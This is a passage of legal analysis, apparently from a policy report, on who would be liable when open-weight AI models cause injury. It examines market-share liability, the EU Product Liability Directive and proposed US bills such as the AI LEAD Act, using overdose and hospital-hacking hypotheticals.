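Under *Sindell*, the first developer would pay 60 per cent of the damages although it created 30 per cent of the danger, and the developer of the most dangerous model would pay only 10 per cent. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one downloader can make any number of copies.

The New York Court of Appeals rejected market-share liability in *Hamilton* for much the same reason. The jury had awarded Fox and his mother $4 million, with the three companies to pay about $522,000 of it based on their shares of the national handgun market. The court objected that guns are not identical and that each company had marketed them differently, so a company's sales did not reflect the risk it had created. It added that losing the evidence does not by itself justify abandoning the ordinary rule.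 Courts elsewhere have rejected market-share liability for lead paint pigment, asbestos and perfume on similar grounds.

A court could try to divide liability by how dangerous each model is instead of how often it was downloaded, as in the last column of the table. It would need reliable tests of each model, and developers would dispute the figures. It would also have to allow for attackers who used no open-weight model.

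Market-share liability could work better for identical copies. If twenty people republish the same flawed variant and nobody knows which copy the start-up used, each has supplied the same danger. But most of them will be hobbyists, whom strict liability does not cover. Claimants also have less need for the doctrine here, because they can already identify the person who made the variant or the developer of the base model.

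### Which losses count

Strict products liability covers physical injury and damage to property other than the defective product. In the hospital example, the patient can claim for her injury, and the hospital can claim if the attack ruins a scanner. Whether deleted records count as damaged property is less certain.

Plaintiffs usually can't recover purely financial losses in strict liability or negligence. Under this "economic-loss rule", the hospital would struggle to recover the ransom or the income it lost from cancelled operations if it had suffered no other harm. Ramakrishnan notes that the rule might also complicate a claim by a bank customer whose savings a hacker stole with a model's help. The rule excludes much of the harm from AI-assisted crime, because that harm is often purely financial.

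A person with a physical injury can ordinarily also claim for the distress that comes with it. Whether someone can claim for distress alone, such as a patient who learns that criminals have read her psychiatric records, varies by state and often depends on whether she was in physical danger. Ramakrishnan wants courts to change the law by allowing more negligence claims for financial and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

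### Winning against someone who cannot pay

A patient who proves her case may still be unable to collect damages. The hobbyist may have published his variant under a false name. If she finds him, he may own little, and his home insurance may not cover the claim. A company can also go bankrupt, as Vitek did after its jaw implants failed. The RAND report warns that a large enough disaster could bankrupt even an AI developer, and a company that can lose only what it owns has less reason to fear the largest claims.

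Foreign developers present another obstacle, because a state's courts have power over a company from abroad only if it has enough connection with that state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts had no power over an English manufacturer whose metal-cutting machine had injured a worker there, largely because the company had not aimed its business at New Jersey. A foreign laboratory that uploads weights for anyone in the world to download could make the same argument. The argument is weaker for a company such as Alibaba if it also rents servers to customers in the patient's state.

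Even if the patient wins that argument, she may still be unable to collect. If the developer has no assets in the United States, she must ask a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse. The AI LEAD Act would address part of the problem by requiring foreign developers to register an agent in the United States.

Because of these obstacles, liability tends to fall on the deployer. The start-up has a name, an address and paying customers in the patient's state, and the patient can prove which app she used. The start-up may also have to pay for other people's mistakes. Suppose a jury awards the patient $2 million and assigns half the responsibility to the hobbyist, 30 per cent to the start-up and 20 per cent to a foreign developer. In a state that makes each defendant liable for the whole award, the start-up owes all $2 million and must try to recover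 their shares from the other two, whom it may never reach. In a state that limits each defendant to its own share, the start-up owes $600,000 and the patient bears the other $1.4 million.

In the hospital example, the attacker is the deployer, so the injured patient may do best to sue the hospital, which is easy to find and probably insured. If the attacker got in through a leaked password or software that the hospital had failed to update, she can sue it for negligence without identifying the model he used.

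## How the European Union's directive treats free and open-source models

American courts have to decide by analogy whether strict liability covers a downloadable model, but European courts will have a law that explicitly covers software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and requires all 27 EU member states to hold manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. However, it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

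The Directive has articles, which each member state must write into its own law, and recitals, which explain the articles and help courts interpret them.

### Are weights software or information?

Article 4 lists software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. Under recital 13, software is a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, so the Los Angeles judge's view that a platform is a service would not help a defendant in Europe. The recital lists AI systems as software and treats their providers as manufacturers. It also states that information, such as e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software", is not a product.

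The Directive does not mention weights. A developer could argue that a weight file is a table of numbers that does nothing until somebody else's program loads it. The developer could also argue that the EU's AI Act, a separate law on AI safety, distinguishes a model from an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. On that view, a developer that only publishes weights does not provide an AI system.

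The claimant has the better argument. According to Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a computer runs a model by calculating with its weights. People don't read weights the way they read e-books or source code. It would also be strange if a model were a product while it ran on the developer's server but stopped being one when a customer downloaded it.

The patient in the overdose example may not need to win this argument. The start-up's app is plainly software, and Article 4 defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that somebody integrates into a product. The weights inside the app fit that description, so she could sue the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component.

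Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, suggests that AI companies might cite the *Krone* judgment in their defense. In that case, a newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the Ninth Circuit had held about the mushroom guide. Bertuzzi points out, however, that *Krone* concerned a newspaper, not a component that makes another product work.

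### When a free model is commercial

The Directive covers supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge" if it occurs in the course of a commercial activity, but does not define commercial activity. Recital 26 gives the example of products that a business supplies in a sponsoring campaign, which still have "an economic or business character". This treatment resembles the American rule on promotional giveaways. A cloud company that publishes a model to sell server time would find it hard to call the release non-commercial.

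Under Recital 14, supply is also commercial if the supplier takes personal data in exchange for the software and uses it for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Suppose a university asks everyone who downloads its model for a name, an employer and an email address. It should keep the exclusion if it uses the addresses only to announce security fixes, but it probably loses it if it passes them to a sponsor that is looking for customers. Using the addresses to warn people that the model gives dangerous dosing answers is a less clear case, because a dosing error is a safety problem but not obviously a security one. A court would have little reason to penalise a university for such a warning, but a nervous university might not collect addresses at all.

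Under the same recital, writing or contributing to open-source software does not count as putting it on the market. Posting it on an open repository does not count either, unless the person posting it does so commercially. Non-profit organisations are also outside the Directive in principle, unless they share software commercially. The hobbyist in the example and most university laboratories are therefore safe from strict liability.

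The Directive's sponsorship example suggests that an indirect benefit to the company is enough to make a release commercial. The Directive has no wording that limits commercial releases to those where the company earns money from the model itself. The EU used wording similar to that in the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital products. According to OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023), the negotiators clarified the position of open-source products "that are not monetised by their manufacturers".

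### Do restricted licences qualify?

The exclusion covers only free and open-source software, and many open-weight models may not qualify. Under recital 14, the developer must share the source code openly, and the licence must let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. A research-only licence fails this test, and a licence that forbids particular uses probably does too, even if the developer added the restriction for safety. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so it does not give everyone the same freedom.

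It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, compares the definitions in several EU laws. Under the AI Act's definition, the developer should publish the parameters, "including the weights", with information about the model's architecture and use. The Directive's recital mentions only source code. A court could borrow the AI Act's definition, or it could decide that a developer who keeps the training code and data private has not shared the source code.

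Whether a developer supplies its model commercially matters more than the licence it uses. A university whose licence fails the open-source test can still avoid liability under Article 11, which exempts a manufacturer that proves it did not place the product on the market. Only commercial supply counts as placing a product on the market, so the university would have to prove that its release was not commercial. The directive covers a company that supplies its model commercially, however permissive its licence.

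### A free model inside a paid product

Under Recital 15, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product can be held liable to an injured person for the software's defects, but the software's author cannot. The start-up in the example would therefore have to compensate the patient for an error in the hobbyist's variant. It could not use the Directive to recover the money from the hobbyist, because Article 14 gives it a claim only against others who are liable under the Directive.

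If the base model's developer supplied it commercially, the patient can also sue that developer. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and under Article 12 she can recover the full amount from either.

The component's manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect was caused by the finished product's design or by instructions from that product's manufacturer. This defence fails if the base model confuses milligrams with micrograms, but it should succeed if the start-up told a cautious model to leave out its advice and state a single number. American courts would probably decide these cases similarly, but the Directive has no special protection for suppliers of raw materials or for those who sell to sophisticated buyers. In Europe, DuPont would have had to prove that Vitek's design caused the jaw implants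 to fail.

A start-up that has compensated the patient can ordinarily try to recover a share from a commercial developer. Article 12 lets a small software supplier exclude such claims by contract. The EU counts a business as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, including any linked companies. Bertuzzi suggests that large AI companies may try to put similar waivers in their licences. Neither these waivers nor an "as is" clause affects the patient's claim, because Article 15 forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

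### Fine-tuning and control

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer under Article 8. Other safety laws may define which modifications are substantial. Where they do not, the change must meet two conditions in Article 4:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
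2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

New Jersey's *Soler* decision also combined function and danger, but the directive's reference to the risk assessment can work against careful developers. If a developer writes down that people will tune its model for medicine, a software company that tunes it for medicine can argue that the developer foresaw the change, so the modification was not substantial. If the developer had written nothing, the company would lose that argument. The company may be liable anyway, because Article 4 treats anyone who puts their own name on a product as its manufacturer.

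A fine-tuner can also avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product the modification did not affect. This defence works better for a refurbished car than for a model, because fine-tuning can alter every weight. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be that the original model gives the same dangerous answer.

The definition of control is a bigger problem for developers. A manufacturer controls a modification if it "authorises or consents to" it, and an open-weight licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. Article 11 ordinarily excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after release, but not if a substantial modification within its control caused the defect. Read literally, these rules would make a commercial developer strictly liable for a defect that a stranger introduced by training the model on data with a misplaced decimal point.

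Recital 18 helps the developer somewhat, because it says that a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of another company's component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to forbid it. A licence that expressly permits changes goes further than that, so it might count as consent. But in the recital's main example, a manufacturer agrees to let another company update its smart appliances and can decide which company to trust, whereas the developer of an open-weight model does not choose who modifies it. A sensible court would therefore require consent to a particular modification, though the text does not clearly say so.

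A manufacturer also keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this idea of control does not reflect how software develops or how differently people use it. An open-weight developer can always post a corrected file, so a claimant could argue that the developer never gives up control and is liable for failing to correct a known danger. Recital 51 relieves a manufacturer of liability for a missing security update if the manufacturer cannot control whether the owner installs the update. By analogy, a developer that publishes a correction should not be liable if the start-up ignores it. A developer that learns of the unit error and does nothing has a weaker case.

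### Defects, evidence and losses

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 bases this standard on the expectations of the public at large, so it matters less that most people who download weights are programmers. The claimant does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

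The standard is still vague. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor at Swansea, questioned in Bertuzzi's article how much safety anyone can expect from a program that learns by itself. A developer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would fail for a dosing error that appears within an hour of testing.

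The patient must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records, such as safety tests. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury; or
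- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

The recitals illustrate an obvious malfunction with an exploding glass bottle, like the one that injured Gladys Escola.

The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, causation or both because the case is technically complex, she has to show only that what she is trying to prove is likely, and the court then presumes it. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut every presumption. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, called the rule on complexity a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it.

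Open weights may make that presumption harder to obtain, at least for the defect. If the patient's expert can download the model and ask it ten thousand dosing questions, a judge may doubt that the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect. If a criminal used an unknown model, the presumptions do not help the victim identify which developer to sue.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. If a criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot claim for its records or lost income. A patient injured because her treatment was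 delayed can claim if a defect in the model helped cause the injury. Article 13 prevents the developer from reducing its liability by blaming the criminal.

### The overdose in Europe and in the United States

| Defendant | Under the Directive | Under US common law |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up selling the app | Strictly liable, even for an inherited flaw | Strictly liable if the court treats the app as a product |
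| Hobbyist who tuned the model for free | Liable only under national fault rules | Liable only in negligence |
| Cloud company that made the base model | Probably strictly liable if the flaw was in the base model | Arguably strictly liable |
| University that made the base model | Usually liable only under national fault rules | Probably liable only in negligence |
| Host that only stores the files | Probably protected as an intermediary | Probably protected by Section 230 |

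The cloud company's position differs most between the United States and Europe. In the United States, a patient would have to persuade a court that weights are a product and that a free release was commercial distribution. In many states, she would also have to identify a safer design. In Europe, she would still have to argue that weights are a product, but Article 4 establishes that free supply can be commercial, and she would not have to identify a safer design.

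The claimant may also find it easier to reach someone who can pay. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 lets her sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. This rule could expose a host that accepts anonymous uploads to liability, but recital 38 preserves the protection that another EU law gives to platforms acting only as intermediaries.

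### Which countries are ready

Member states must have their national laws in force by 9 December 2026. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one. The European Union corrected it in May 2026.

The 1985 law still governs products placed on the market before the new directive applies. "Placing on the market" means making a product available for the first time, so a model first published in 2025 arguably falls under the 1985 law even if somebody downloads it in 2027. A paid app that the start-up launches on top of that model in 2027 would fall under the new directive.

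At least four countries have passed laws implementing the Directive. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Germany's parliament followed in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Other countries will probably be late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, and Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to sue under that country's existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

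Member states may make their rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive's only where it allows this, but some differences are emerging. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could help claimants. Finland also plans to use the Directive's option to refuse the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

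### The argument over a further law

The Directive leaves a claim against the hobbyist or the university to each country's rules on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability act that would also cover how companies develop and test their models. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides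 a full set of rules.

The centre-right is not entirely united. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names the German conservative Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who have spoken about gaps in the law. But Parliament cannot introduce the legislation itself; the Commission would have to propose it. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that month that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents.

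## How proposed US laws would change the answer

American legislators could decide by statute, as the European Union has, whether strict liability covers freely downloadable models. Some recent bills would make it easier to sue the developers of these models, while others would limit liability or stop states from imposing it.

The most far-reaching proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, would create a federal products liability claim for injuries caused by AI. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. In a committee press release, Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI product. The bill reaches further than that comparison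 suggests, because it covers individuals as well as businesses like toy makers.

### Strict liability without a business

The AI LEAD Act classifies AI systems as products. Its definition covers "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that can make, or help make, predictions, recommendations or decisions using methods such as machine learning. It includes systems that "operate in conjunction with" other software, so a developer probably could not avoid the definition by arguing that a weight file does nothing by itself.

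The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system, for their own use or someone else's. The strict liability claim depends on the product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", and the distribution need not be commercial. University laboratories and hobbyists would therefore lose their best defence under the Third Restatement. The bill would extend strict liability to hobbyists, which Ramakrishnan warned against.

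A host that only stores model files would probably not be liable under the bill. It does not design the models, and it is not a deployer, because the bill defines a deployer as someone who "uses or operates" a system. A host that also runs models for customers is a deployer.

The bill also addresses the argument that nobody designs a model's weights. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data, training, testing, fine-tuning, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result. A patient could therefore include inadequate testing in a design claim, but the definition does not mention the decision to release the model.

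The sponsors state in the bill that it sets rules for products "without implicating expressive speech". A defendant could still raise the First Amendment, and a court would have to answer the question that Judge Conway postponed in *Garcia*.

### When the licence permits any change

Under the strict liability clause, a developer is not liable for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". A change is substantial only if a deployer made it deliberately and it alters the model's purpose, use, function or design. It does not count if the developer authorised it or reasonably anticipated it when the model left the developer's control.

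A licence that lets anyone change the model for any purpose authorises every change. Read literally, the bill would not treat any of those changes as a substantial modification, so the developer could never use that defence. The defence would cover only changes that the developer forbids and does not expect. Forbidding people to remove the model's refusals would therefore help the developer only a little, because developers know that some people will do it anyway.

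Even without this defence, the developer would be liable for a variant only if the patient proved that the model was defective when the developer distributed it and that the defect caused her injury. The developer should therefore win without the defence if the base model was sound and the hobbyist trained it on a dosing table with a misplaced decimal point. But if the base model already confused milligrams with micrograms, the defence would fail even if the hobbyist changed the model drastically, because those changes were not the sole cause of the injury.

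The definition matters most when someone deliberately removes the refusals. The patient could argue that the original model was defective because people could foreseeably remove its safeguards. In a New York case, the developer would answer with *Robinson*, the decision about the hole in the safety gate. It would have no such rule against the federal claim, so it would have to convince the jury that its design was reasonably safe.

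A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model is probably a developer under the bill, because it treats fine-tuning as part of design and anyone who designs a system as a developer. The bill also makes a deployer liable as a developer if he makes a substantial modification, but under its definition he has not made a substantial modification if the licence authorises every change.

If a developer does not specify an intended use, a court must infer one from "the targeted market and manner of distribution". A developer that offers a general-purpose model to everyone arguably intends almost every use, which makes it hard to accuse the start-up of misuse. The bill therefore gives developers a reason to write narrow licences, but those restrictions could stop a model from qualifying as free and open-source software in Europe.

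### Does the patient need a safer design?

The bill lets an injured person sue for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express factual promise, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Only the last claim is strict, and it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care" and never dealt with the injured person. This is close to the wording of section 402A.

A claimant who alleges careless design must usually identify a reasonable alternative. The bill does not repeat that requirement for the strict claim, and it does not define "unreasonably dangerous". A patient would therefore bring the strict claim and argue that she need not propose a safer model. The developer would reply that Congress cannot have meant the strict claim to be easier to prove than the careless-design claim. The patient's reading fits the text better, but a court might still borrow the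 risk-utility test from state law and ask about alternatives.

The bill also lets a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, but only for the careless-design claim. A patient who wants to use that rule should bring both claims.

### Lost money and distress

State products liability law ordinarily excludes purely financial losses. The AI LEAD Act would cover "financial or reputational injury" as well as emotional distress. A bank customer who proved a defect in a model could claim for savings that a hacker used it to steal, and a patient could claim for the distress of learning that criminals had read her psychiatric records.

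Liability for purely financial losses would greatly increase what a non-commercial developer could owe. Suppose a hobbyist's free bookkeeping model makes a tax error that costs 2,000 freelancers $500 each. He would face $1 million in claims even though none of them was physically hurt.

Whether businesses can sue is less clear. If an attacker locks a hospital's computers, the ransom and lost income are financial injuries, and the section on developers has "harm to business or consumer" in its title. But the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Unless the sponsors correct this, the hospital probably cannot sue under the Act for its own losses.

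### Waivers, absent developers and old models

The bill would prohibit contracts and terms of use that waive an injured person's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. This would affect the "as is" clause even between businesses, where courts now often enforce it, so the start-up would have a better chance of recovering its losses from the base model's developer. People could also sue over the prohibited clause, and the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties. Many developers would have to rewrite their open-weight licences, which commonly contain such clauses.

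If the patient cannot sue the developer because the developer is insolvent, outside the court's power or otherwise out of reach, the deployer is liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. In the earlier example of a $2 million award, the start-up owed only $600,000 in a state that limits each defendant to its own share. Under the bill, it could owe the full $2 million. It would have a right to recover the rest from a hobbyist and a foreign developer, but it may never reach them either.

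If the developer is present and able to pay, however, the court must dismiss the deployer unless the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the model. This would depart considerably from the common law, under which a commercial seller can be liable for defects it did not cause. But the start-up may still be liable. It designed and coded the app, which is itself an AI system under the bill, so the patient could sue it as the app's developer.

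The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making a model available there. The Attorney General would publish a register of agents and could ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from deploying its models. The rule has no exception for small developers, so it would seem to cover a student in Lyon who uploads a variant that Americans can download. Having an agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit, but nothing in the bill gives American courts power over a developer because it appointed one, or helps a patient collect money abroad.

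Unlike the EU's Directive, the Act would cover older models, because it would apply to every lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the injury or the conduct that caused it came earlier. A developer that published weights in 2024 could therefore be strictly liable for them, even though it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The AI LEAD Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it. States could keep or pass stronger protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill and another Hawley proposal would set back American AI and the economy. That objection is strongest for non-commercial developers, who would face the same strict liability as the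 largest companies but have no customers to share the cost.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's proposal, published in July 2026, is for state legislatures and has no legal force unless a state passes it. Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, defines a "frontier" developer in two ways. The first is by computing power: the developer has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that each state can adjust. Few developers have done this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so each of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering needed about

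6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations,

which is more than 4,000 times below the threshold.

The second definition is much broader. It covers anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a model of any size that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and that could cause death or serious injury if it operated without meaningful human control. A claimant could argue that any general model capable of recommending a fatal dose qualifies, and that a hobbyist who maintains a variant of it is a frontier developer. If the aim is to cover only the most powerful models, as the name suggests, the definition needs to be narrower.

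The bill would make frontier models products, however the developer supplies them. It would also treat a model's harmful outputs as "the product of the model", which would help a patient whose complaint is about the answer she received. But this treatment of outputs makes the bill more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that concerns only the software.

The bill would make frontier developers manufacturers, expressly including the developer of a base model and any developer that "released model weights" that enabled the harmful deployment. Such a developer could escape manufacturer status only by proving that somebody substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would never count as a substantial alteration, nor would any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

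The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have almost no defence based on modification. It knows that people can tune a released model for medicine, remove its refusals or merge it with another model. Even the misplaced decimal point would probably count as a mistake made during routine fine-tuning. The developer would still be a manufacturer, but the patient would have to prove a defect that caused her injury.

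The bill keeps each state's existing rules on defects and adds factors for courts to consider. Some are reasonable tests of an open release, such as whether the developer checked what its model does after somebody fine-tunes away the safeguards. Others concern monitoring how people use a model and withdrawing it after an incident, which favours developers that keep their weights private. Frontier developers would also have to keep records for six years, including logs of the model's behaviour, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that fails to produce them. This would allow a court to automatically penalise an open-weight developer for having no logs from other people's computers, which it should not do.

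The bill does not clearly settle whether developers can be liable for models they supply for free. A university could count as a manufacturer under the bill and still argue that the relevant state's products liability law applies only to commercial distribution. Because the bill relies on existing state law, it would not obviously create strict products liability in a state that lacks it, such as Virginia.

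Hosts would face more liability under the state bill than under the AI LEAD Act. The bill defines a distributor as anyone who makes a frontier model available in the course of business, "including by hosting". If a host's conduct helped cause the injury, it would share liability with the developer and the start-up, and the patient could collect the whole award from any of them. But a state law cannot override Section 230, which probably protects a host that only stores files.

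### Maryland's exemption for open-source users

Maryland's House Bill 712, the General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), does not include a strict liability claim, although it takes much of its wording from the AI LEAD Act or from a source the two share. Delegate Grammer introduced the bill in February 2026 with a proposed effective date of 1 October 2026, and the House assigned it to the Judiciary Committee.

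The bill's definition of a developer excludes a person who uses an open-source system and "does not substantially modify" it. This exclusion protects people who run someone else's model, but not the laboratory that published it. A hobbyist who retrains the model for medicine probably loses the exclusion, while one who only compresses the model may keep it. The bill does not define "substantially" or "open source", so a model with a restrictive licence might not qualify as open source.

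The bill would favor the start-up. If the start-up runs the hobbyist's variant unchanged, it is a deployer, not a developer, and a deployer is liable in a developer's place only if it substantially changes or intentionally misuses the product. The bill also exempts an individual or small business with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users, so a firm with 12 employees could qualify even if it had a million users. The patient could still sue the start-up under existing law, which the bill would leave in place.

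To win a design claim against the base model's developer, the patient would have to prove carelessness, a defect the developer knew or should have known about, and a practical alternative design. The text also requires her to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses. This looks like a drafting mistake, since a claimant would normally want to prove that the developer failed to account for them.

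A developer could qualify for a presumption that its product is not defective by testing the product properly, reducing foreseeable risks and disclosing them "directly to deployers and consumers". A company that hosts a chatbot can show its users a notice, but an open-weight developer cannot directly warn a patient it does not know about, so careful testing might not be enough to qualify.

The bill exempts systems "used only for peer-reviewed scientific research", so a university would lose the exemption once the start-up puts the university's model in an app. A similar Illinois proposal, Senator Rachel Ventura's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would also make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially changes the system or intentionally misuses it.

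### The shield that OpenAI backed

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting opposing bills in Illinois, as Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI backed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which Cutinello describes in The Daily Line as the company's own initiative. The bill would protect developers from liability for some of the worst harms AI could cause.

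The protection covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing to train. It applies to "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report of its test results would be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

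The protection would not affect our patient's claim, since one overdose is far below the threshold. It matters more to the victims of a biological attack. If a developer published a model's weights after careless testing, those victims could not sue it even for negligence, provided it had followed its protocol and was not reckless. The protocol must describe monitoring only "to the extent" that the developer deploys the model itself, so a developer would not lose the protection by releasing weights that nobody can monitor.

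There is a reasonable case for some limit on liability. A disaster on this scale could bankrupt almost any developer, so beyond a certain point the threat of higher damages adds little deterrence. Developers would also know in advance what they had to publish. But this bill requires too little in return. It requires a "high-level summary" of the developer's procedures and sets no minimum standard for them, so a developer could qualify for the limit by following a weak protocol.

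Illinois bill SB3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The governor signed a different Illinois law on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that this law requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year.

### Federal laws that could override the states

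Congress can also limit liability by preempting, or overriding, state law. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says large developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, the draft would in exchange override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment.

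Ordinary negligence and products liability law should survive federal preemption, because they do not specifically regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute's bill is more likely to be preempted, since it would judge developers partly on how they trained and tested their models. A state could reply that the bill regulates harm after release. Publishing weights is hard to classify as either development or deployment, because the developer has finished developing the model and leaves its deployment to others.

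Other drafts would combine a federal duty with preemption of state law. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states pass stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. That bill would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A patient gets no compensation from a duty that only the government can enforce, so she would be worse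 off if such a law also displaced her state claim.

### The senators' push of 30 September

On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that break into computer systems. He argued that AI systems are "a product" and that a company should be responsible if it makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents.

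As Hawley had described the plan, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. That standard is harder for a claimant to meet than strict liability or negligence, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The bill would not help someone suing over an overdose, but a patient injured by an attack on her hospital might prove recklessness if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could break into hospital networks unaided. She would also have to persuade the court that publishing the weights was part of the model's design.

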